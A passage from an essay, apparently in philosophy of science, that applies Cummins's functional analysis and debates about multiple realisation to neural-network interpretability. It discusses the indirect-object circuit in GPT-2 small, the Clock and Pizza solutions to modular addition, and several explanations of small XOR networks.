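| 100 | 3 | 100 |

The repeated-addition machine takes about twice as long to compute 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*. Cummins calls this the "linearity effect". The partial-products machine takes about the same time for both and slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit. The linearity effect is a by-product of one way of multiplying, so nobody would build a theory of multiplication to explain it. But it is useful as evidence, because it lets an observer who can't open the machines tell them apart by timing them, even though their answers are identical.

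Timing a machine doesn't always show which method it uses. Cummins imagines a third machine that multiplies by some other method, computes how long repeated addition would have taken, and waits that long before it answers. One might detect this by disabling its timer, or by giving it numbers so large that calculating the delay takes too long. He thinks a real dispute in psychology has this form. People take longer to say whether two shapes match the further one has to turn to line up with the other. They may be turning something like a picture in their heads, in which case the delay is a by-product, or they may be using what they know about how long real objects take to turn.

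Timing is less useful for telling transformers apart, because a transformer performs the same number of operations on any text of a given length, regardless of how hard the question is. Researchers therefore have to get most of the evidence that reaction times provide in psychology from the pattern of a network's errors and how it responds to damage.

### The indirect-object circuit

Cummins remarked in 2000 that people can train a network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, and can end up with little idea how the network does it. He added that a network is still much easier to study than a living brain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known attempt to find out how one network, GPT-2 small, performs indirect-object identification, the task of working out, for example, that John gave the drink to Mary. GPT-2 small dates from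 2019 and was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. According to Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a university course page, researchers before 2022 had mostly probed parts of how a network performs a task, and a couple of studies that year began to trace whole circuits.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

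The functional analysis they proposed is short:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They then looked for attention heads that carry out these steps, working backwards from the output. Their main method, path patching, replaces what a head sends along one route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" shrinks, that route carried information the preference depended on.

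Three attention heads near the end of the network, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, had a large direct effect on the answer. An attention head assigns weights to earlier positions in the text and draws information from each in proportion. At the end of the sentence, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also seem to copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

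The name movers attend to Mary because four earlier heads steer them away from John. These "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) get their information from heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. They receive mainly the position of the earlier "John". Altering this position information reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% of the amount that disrupting the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting those heads.

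GPT-2 small detects the repetition in two ways. Some heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, called induction heads, attend to the word *after* the first "John", and rely on other heads to mark that word as following "John". So one step of the analysis has two kinds of realiser in a single network, and we group them together because of what they contribute to the task.

### How well did the circuit do?

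The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. (The workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.) Wang and colleagues tested it against three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages. The score difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's performance. To test minimality, they checked whether each component contributes, and each accounted for at least 1% of the original score difference in a suitable test.

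Completeness is harder to satisfy. Suppose a network contains two independent circuits for the same task. A researcher who finds only one of them will have a perfectly faithful circuit and half an explanation. To detect this, one removes the same set of components *K* from the circuit *C* and from the whole model *M*, and compares how well each does afterwards. With *F* as the average score difference, the quantity

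$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of *K*. It was small when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random and when they removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the gap was as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original preference. The circuit is therefore missing something, and they didn't know what. A smaller, cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness although it was plainly less complete, so faithfulness on its own is weak evidence.

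Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of the analysis. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing them all left the model unable to do the task.

The most surprising result was that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the score difference by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and the circuit includes eight of these as "backup name movers". On Cummins's 1975 account of functions, this doesn't show that the name movers were unimportant. A part has a function if what it can do helps to explain how the system exercises its capacity, even if the system can work without it. For example, a healthy person can do without the left kidney because the right one can cope alone, but the left kidney's function is still to remove waste from the blood.

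The analysis also led to something like a linearity effect. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was only 0.4%. A network that worked out who was giving what to whom shouldn't make this mistake. The evidence is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit, and that in these cases the S-inhibition heads behaved in ways their analysis didn't cover.

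They didn't know whether the compensation by backup heads was specific to their task. The work on self-repair described earlier has since found it elsewhere, and has cast doubt on whether such backups are idle beforehand. Other researchers have traced circuits for other tasks. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the indirect-object task, to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that reports it may be reproducing it from training data, so its answer is poor evidence that it can discover circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the main types of head from the published account, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

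### Is functional analysis too permissive?

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. We say that its function is to pump. On Cummins's definition, *x* functions as a pump in a system only relative to an analysis that explains some capacity of the system partly by the fact that *x* can pump. But the circulatory system also has the capacity to make a variable throbbing noise, which can be explained by the noises its parts make. Relative to that explanation, the definition seems to make thumping a function of the heart too.

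Cummins replied that such an analysis is possible but hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting the simpler its component capacities are than the capacity it explains, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the explanation depends on how they are organised. Explaining a throbbing noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts. Explaining a machine's ability to solve logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros does very well. He conceded that this is a matter of degree and that philosophers might find it disappointing.

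The indirect-object circuit does reasonably well by this standard. Copying a name and detecting a repeat are simpler than working out who received the drink, and they produce the right answer only if the steps happen in the right order. Two of its heads, the "negative name movers", are harder to fit in because they lower the score of whichever name they attend to, and so contribute nothing to the capacity to answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model to hedge its predictions, which would reduce the loss from its mistakes in training. If so, they have a function relative to the capacity to predict text with low error, but not relative to the capacity to answer "Mary". Cummins's account allows this, just as a biologist can say that an organ helps with digestion but not with breathing.

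Some philosophers want a stricter rule. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993), McClamrock suggests that functional analysis should also consider how the system came to have the part. For a network, that would mean looking at training. Wang and colleagues guessed, for example, that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards robustness. Cummins would say this answers a different question. What hearts do can't by itself explain why animals have hearts, since an artificial pump would also circulate the blood. Similarly, we can find out what a backup head does without knowing how it got there.

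Cummins's reply deals with the example of the thumping heart, but his three criteria only measure how interesting an analysis would be if it were true. An ingenious analysis can satisfy all three and still be false of the system. Critics of functional analysis have emphasised this second problem more than the first.

### Is it an unfinished description of a mechanism?

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* (2011), argue that a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, rather than a separate kind of explanation, and that adding the missing structure completes it. They infer that psychology isn't autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, finds three claims here. The first two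 are that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, and that functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation. The third, which is the one that would count against psychologists' explanations, is that functional analyses are *unsatisfactory* until someone fills in the missing structure.

Craver argued in 2007 that if the boxes in a flow chart don't correspond to components, the chart either redescribes the behaviour or shows only how a system might *possibly* produce it. The work on indirect-object identification seems to support him. Many programs would output "Mary", and the three-step procedure became a serious candidate for what GPT-2 small does only when Wang and colleagues matched the steps to particular attention heads and intervened on those heads.

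Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, in the same issue of *Synthese*, entitled *Neuroscience and its philosophy*, answers Craver's earlier argument. Weiskopf says that Craver's position conflates separate questions. The evidence for a model determines whether it shows how a system possibly works or how it actually works, while the model's accuracy and detail determine whether it is a sketch or complete. A functional analysis can be well supported, accurate and detailed without mentioning any parts. Suppose we analyse a child's ability to do division as a combination of abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. We can test for each of these abilities separately, and we might find that she actually does division some other way. The evidence for our analysis can therefore improve without anyone looking at her brain.

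Weiskopf also argues that some good psychological models could never become descriptions of parts. One model of how people recognise objects contains infinitely fast links that make distant units fire together, though its designers knew that no such links exist. The links represent the fact that brain regions synchronise, but they do not correspond to any fibre. In models of how people sort things into categories, attention acts at a particular "place" in the processing, but it may have no particular place in the brain. Researchers can still intervene on attention by distracting people, and the models predict how their judgements will change. If a mechanist replies that a process spread over much of the brain also counts as a part, Weiskopf thinks that the word "mechanism" no longer means very much.

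A classic memory experiment also supports him. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, takes it from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. They took as long to answer when it had been on the list as when it hadn't. If they had stopped checking once they found a match, they would have been faster, on average, when the digit was on the list. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list before answering. This explains the equal times, and it is hard to see what a description of the neurons would add. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, likewise maintains that psychological explanations can have force when we know nothing about the underlying neurology.

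Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about explanations of a single episode of behaviour, when we want to know everything that made a difference to it. But she concedes that their argument fails for explanations of a general type of behaviour. Different individuals may go through the same steps with different structures, and when they do, there is good reason to describe the steps and leave out the structures.

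This division seems right for networks as well. An explanation of why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" just now is incomplete if it omits the particular heads involved. But a list of those heads does not explain how networks in general pick the right name, because the head in the same location in another network may do something else. Only the three steps could be common to all networks, and a functional analysis of one network does not guarantee that they are. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. They found that a small set of heads directly affected the answer there too, but not all of them attended to the two names.

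## Do separately trained networks perform the same function in different ways?

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium might be a case of multiple realisation, but they also differ in size. Any two networks differ in some way, so we first need to know which differences count as multiple realisation.

### Differences that don't count

Here is a very small network with one input *x* and two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Its function *f* is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone:

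$$y = 2f(3x) + 5f(x-1)$$

If *x* is 2, the output is 12 + 5 = 17. Swapping the two hidden units, as described earlier, gives 5 + 12, which is the same output. Making the weight into a ReLU unit ten times larger and the weight out of it ten times smaller also leaves the output unchanged, since 0.2*f*(30*x*) always equals 2*f*(3*x*). Researchers call such changes weight symmetries. A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ equivalent orderings. An explanation of one ordering applies to the others once we relabel the units.

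Some harmless differences are harder to spot. Two networks can hold the same information along different directions in activation space, just as two maps can show the same streets with north at the top or on the left. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, based on a small transformer and a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, that networks trained from different random seeds typically differ in this way, with feature directions that match only after a suitable rotation.

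In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves between four states with fixed probabilities. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, though their weights had almost nothing in common. He then looked for the directions in each network's activations that were both very active and influential on the output. Keeping only three such directions, out of 64 dimensions, preserved the accuracy, and removing them reduced it to chance. The three-dimensional spaces from different networks lay nearly at right angles to one another, but the activations within them correlated at about 0.99 after a linear transformation.

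So these networks have different weights but share a mechanism, or at least a large part of one. However, any network generally needs three dimensions to tell four states apart. The shared core may therefore be something any solution to this task needs, and a harder task might allow networks to differ more.

### How different do the mechanisms have to be?

Philosophers have debated the same question about brains. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that the standard examples of multiple realisation depend on describing mental states in less detail than brains. Philosophers describe pain so coarsely that humans and octopuses both have it, but describe brains so finely that the two species' brains differ. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) summarises their point that if we described pain and brains in equal detail, humans and octopuses would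 be alike in both or different in both, depending on how much detail we used.

Lawrence Shapiro turned a similar worry into a dilemma in 2000. If two realisers don't differ in what matters to the function, they count as only one realisation. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design, for example, remove corks in the same way. If the realisers do differ in what matters, the kind they share may be of little use to science. A corkscrew with a pair of levers and a waiter's corkscrew work differently, but there may be little to say about both of them except that they remove corks, which we knew already.

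Shapiro has also questioned a well-known example from neuroscience, in which experimenters redirected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the auditory cortex and the ferrets could still see. This is multiple realisation only if the rewired and normal ferrets have similar enough vision and sufficiently different brain structures producing it. But the rewired ferrets saw considerably worse than normal ones, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the structure of a visual cortex.

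Shapiro and Thomas Polger developed these objections in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They count a case as multiple realisation only if the systems share a function and differ physically in what makes each one perform it. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a short summary of the book, they say that natural cases of multiple realisation are relatively uncommon. They don't conclude that neuroscience should replace psychology, because they think a science is justified by giving causal explanations, which it can do whether or not its kinds are multiply realised.

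Whether two real systems perform the same computation in different ways depends on the systems, not on how much detail our descriptions leave out. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), think that the argument that computation is obviously multiply realisable, because the same program runs on different machines, relies on an ambiguity in the word "abstract". A Turing machine with infinite memory is an abstract object, like a number, and no physical thing is identical to it. A description of a real computer is abstract in a different sense, because it leaves out details. A description of a ball rolling down a slope also leaves out details, and nobody concludes from this that rolling is multiply realised.

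Cao adds that a function limits what can perform it, more tightly for brains than philosophers assumed, because brain cells combine signalling with metabolism and much else. But she is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realisation for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter, and she mentions artificial neural networks as fairly successful examples. So a narrow task in a small network should be one of the likelier places to find multiple realisation.

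### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is such a task. It works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with modulus 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses modulus 59, which gives only 3,481 possible questions, so one can check a network's answer to all of them.

Networks that learn this task often arrange the numbers in a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues had reported a transformer that did this and then added the numbers' angles. With modulus 12, the numbers are 30° apart, like the hours on a clock, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

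They also found another method, which they call Pizza. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. Here are three sums whose answer is 1:

| Sum | Positions on the circle | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

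Since 15° and 195° are opposite directions, all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs that sum to 2 have their midpoints on another line, at 30°. The network therefore only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

The Pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With modulus 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The difference appears in the score each method gives to a candidate answer *c*, where *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers:

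$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer. The Pizza score is also multiplied by the distance in the last column of the table, which makes it weaker when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite.

The methods also need different operations. Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*, which attention can do. Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). Zhong and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant. After they isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also measured, on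 a scale from 0 to 1, how little the gap between *a* and *b* affected the score for the right answer. The constant-attention network got 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

Both networks put the numbers on several circles at once, which makes up for the errors that come from using any one circle alone. The Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with its three main circles. The Clock network answered all of them correctly with three.

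Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a mixture of constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two. These results cover only networks with circular arrangements, which under a strict test for circles made up 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The networks that failed the test also answered correctly, but Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them for later. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which may hold for the architectures and training settings that most of those studies use.

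### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory. For example, to find 10 + 3 with modulus 12, you can divide 13 by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 also leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1 because it is the only number on both lists.

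This doesn't work with modulus 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues claim that networks use something like fuzzy lists instead. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three circles, on which consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart (each circle's "frequency"). On the first circle, numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other, because 7 × 17 = 119, one more than twice 59. That circle barely separates the right answer from one that is 7 too high. If we score answers with simple cosines, as McCracken and colleagues do in their model, the right answer gets 1 from each circle, for a total of 3. The answer that is 7 too high gets 0.99 from the first circle, −0.62 from the second and 0.19 from the third, for a total of 0.56.

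They prove that a network with random frequencies needs only a number of them proportional to the logarithm of the modulus to give the right answer a clear lead with high probability. They then trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on many moduli, and fitted simple waves to the neurons. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with its fitted wave without losing accuracy. For transformers, they needed an extra kind of wave after the first layer. The number of frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in line with the theory.

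McCracken and colleagues say that very different Clock or Pizza circuits can still compute the features the algorithm needs, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. On this view, modular addition is multiply realised, but the different circuits implement the same algorithm.

Later in 2025 an overlapping team went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the supposed Clock networks don't use the Clock circuit at all. Their argument begins with the input to a typical neuron in the first layer after attention, which is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*:

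$$\cos(wa + s) + \cos(wb + t)$$

Here *w* is again the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, and *s* and *t* shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal within each neuron, the neurons of one frequency together encode only the sum of two points on a circle, from which Pizza starts. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep the positions of *a* and *b* separate. Neither case gives the sum of their angles, which Clock requires.

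To find out which case occurs, they recorded the pair of inputs that excited each neuron most. (The main text describes 703 networks across four architectures, but the appendix describes 703 of each.) They compared the resulting distributions using a measure that is zero when two distributions are the same. Networks with constant and with learned attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a network that received *a* and *b* side by side and kept them separate. They also downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons, as expected if both networks start from the sum.

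The downloaded networks are good evidence that the two types share much more than Zhong and colleagues thought. But the types still differ on the two older measures, which the appendix also applies. For the symmetry of the network's response to its two inputs, the distance between the types is 0.78, which the appendix labels a very strong difference. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also respond to the ready-added angle. The data seem to support "nearly the same" better than "the same".

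Other researchers haven't agreed on how to describe Clock and Pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still presents them as distinct solutions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the pair as proof that a task can have several algorithmic solutions, then cites the work that unifies the two.

I would put much of the disagreement down to grain:

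| What one compares | Networks with constant and with learned attention |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 questions | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| First layer after attention | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How the score depends on the gap between *a* and *b* | Different on average, with overlap |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Can vary from one training run to the next |
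| Individual weights | Different |

Bechtel and Mundale would presumably point to the fourth row. The networks give the same answers, but if we describe their behaviour in enough detail to include the scores, it differs along with the mechanism. Similarly, Cummins's two multiplying machines gave the same answers but had different timings.

Shapiro's dilemma is less convincing here. If Clock and Pizza circuits really are different, he would expect them to share little beyond the ability to add. Yet the number of frequencies grows logarithmically in both, which isn't part of the definition of modular addition or true of every network that can do the task. One-layer networks without a trainable embedding (a learned list of values for each number) use every available frequency, 29 of them with modulus 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken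 and colleagues say they don't know why. A follower of Kim could reply that the networks in the logarithmic group must then belong to one kind. Even so, researchers found both the generalisation and its limits by testing networks with different circuits.

### Other kinds of arithmetic

Modular addition is what mathematicians call a group operation. Another is combining two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the result of combining two of them usually depends on which is done first.

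Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks trained to combine two elements of a group all use one algorithm. The network represents each element by a matrix, multiplies the matrices and finds the element that matches the product. Adding angles is a special case, since a rotation can be written as a matrix. The three researchers found mixed evidence that networks are alike. Networks repeatedly learned solutions from the same family, but the members they used varied between training runs.

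Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements, and reached a different explanation. According to McCracken and colleagues, these networks were trained under the same conditions. Stander's group proposed that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. For example, all the rearrangements that send the first object to third place form a coset. The network finds the answer by combining several of these sets, much as the remainder method combines its lists.

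McCracken and colleagues take this as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. They also see it as support for their own account, because their fuzzy lists are a looser version of cosets. They conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but their experiments cover only modular addition. It is also unclear how much we can learn from the dispute about differences between networks. If two teams studied similar networks and arrived at different algorithms, they may have described one mechanism in two ways, which can also happen when everyone studies the same network.

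Whether a network's mechanism looks orderly may depend on how we label the numbers. Researchers had reported that networks use all frequencies for modular multiplication, with no clear pattern, unlike for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses a trained transformer after relabelling the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, for instance, 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6, so we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5, as 12 does.

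### Larger networks

Nobody can list every input to a language model or write down the ideal solution, so comparisons have to be less direct. Schiffman studied how six language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), choose between singular and plural verbs. The models came from four families with different architectures and training text. In each model, a single direction in the activations controlled the choice. Removing it made agreement worse, flipping it made the model prefer the wrong verb, and the directions matched across models after alignment.

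That is impressive for models that different companies trained separately. But the task was a choice between two options, which Schiffman measured with a single score, so it isn't surprising that one direction was enough. Indirect-object identification is more informative. Schiffman reports that all six models pass the relevant information through small groups of directions at two sites, and that a linear map from the first site to the second transfers between model families. This suggests that some of what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is common to other models, even if particular heads are not. But the map doesn't show how the heads between the two sites produce the result, and they could do so differently in each model.

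Other researchers compare features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such dictionaries on the same activations from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the random seed. With about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% were shared between seeds. This isn't evidence that networks differ inside, because there was only one language model. When a researcher compares two separately trained models this way, some of the mismatch between their features, perhaps a lot of it, may come from the dictionaries.

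A third approach compares whole representations, the patterns of activation that inputs produce, rather than individual features. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that the link between similarity and performance appears with only one type of measure.

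*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores tend to rise when networks get wider or deeper, even without any real agreement between them. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with what the same two networks would get by chance if the pairing of their inputs were shuffled. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall measures disappeared, but inputs still tended to have the same neighbours in different networks. For example, the photos closest to a photo of a cat in one network tend to be the closest in another, but their distances from it differ.

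*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts these findings but warns that the overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it may be too early to say that networks converge locally and diverge globally. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic point that a correlation between two sets of activations doesn't show that they represent the same thing. To find out whether they do, one would have to look at how each network uses its activations to perform a task.

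That doubt matters for multiple realisation because two networks could represent the same inputs as neighbours and still process them by different algorithms. Networks that follow the same steps might also arrange their information differently. Representational convergence gives us some reason to expect findings about what networks encode to carry over to new networks, but less reason to expect this of findings about the steps they take.

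### The same test score with different behaviour

In all these comparisons, the networks are supposed to perform the same function, and for language models the evidence is usually that they score about equally well on a test. A 2020 experiment by R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen shows how weak that evidence can be. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and trained each one further to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

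The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test questions, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though both sentences use the same words. On questions of this type, the copies' accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

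The model is old and small by present standards, so the effect may not be as large in current systems, but the problem of method remains. Internal differences among the 100 networks would look like multiple realisation if we used only the ordinary test, on which they perform the same function. But many of them compute different functions when tested on the new sentences, so it's no surprise if they also differ inside. Anyone who claims that two language models do the same thing in different ways has to show that they would still do the same thing on inputs outside the test. One can check every input in modular addition, but with a language model one can only try more kinds of sentence, and a finer test may always reveal differences that the last one missed.

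## Can one network have several correct explanations?

Several incompatible explanations of a network may pass all the usual tests, even when researchers can check the network on every possible input. The severity of this non-identifiability depends on what the tests require.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

XOR ("exclusive or") is a logical function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it:

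$$h_1 = f(a+b) \qquad h_2 = f(a+b-1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *f* is again the ReLU, and any *y* above 0.5 counts as an answer of 1. One possible explanation of this network is a simple algorithm that computes *P*, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and *Q*, which is 1 only if both are. It then answers 1 if *P* is 1 and *Q* is 0. On this explanation, *h*₁ carries *P* (any value above zero means 1) and *h*₂ carries *Q*.

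| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | *P* | *Q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm gives the right answers, but so does every other correct way of computing XOR. Causal abstraction is a stricter requirement. It is a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on both have matching results. The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which gives one part of the system the value it would have had on a different input:

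1. Pick a base input, say (1, 1), and a source input, say (0, 1).
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note *Q*, which is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but with this value of *Q*. *P* is still 1, so the answer changes from 0 to 1.
4. Do the same to the network, by running it on the base with the source's value of *h*₂. Since *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is now 0, *y* is 2, which counts as 1.
5. Check whether the two answers agree, as they do here.

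Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of all pairs of base *x* and source *x*′ for which the answers agree. With *N* possible inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x,\,x'} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Algorithm}(x \leftarrow x') = \text{Network}(x \leftarrow x')\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and *P* and *Q* both get a perfect score of 1.

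The test can also rule an explanation out. Another algorithm for XOR computes *R*, which is 1 if only the first input is 1, and *S*, which is 1 if only the second input is 1, and outputs 1 if either *R* or *S* is 1. With (0, 0) as the base, swapping in *R* from the source (1, 0) changes the algorithm's output to 1, while swapping it in from (0, 1) leaves the output at 0. But the network's hidden units depend only on *a* + *b*, so they have the same values for both sources. Any given swap in the network therefore has the same result for both, and the algorithm fails the test even though it predicts every output correctly.

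In a trained network, one variable usually involves many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. Most use linear maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, a pair of circles and a pair of squares show the same relation because the objects in each pair match. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of units, but they could match them to groups of coordinates after rotating the layer's activations.

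### Thousands of explanations for XOR

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR perfectly.

In one search, they looked for circuits first. They ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no mistakes. Then they tried to label every neuron in each of these circuits with a logic gate. A neuron can count as an OR gate, for instance, if some threshold separates its activation on (0, 0) from its activations on the other inputs. The labels of later neurons also have to fit those of earlier ones. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

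In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate variables. They accepted a mapping only if its IIA was 1. After they set aside redundant variants, 159 perfect mappings remained, including some for each algorithm.

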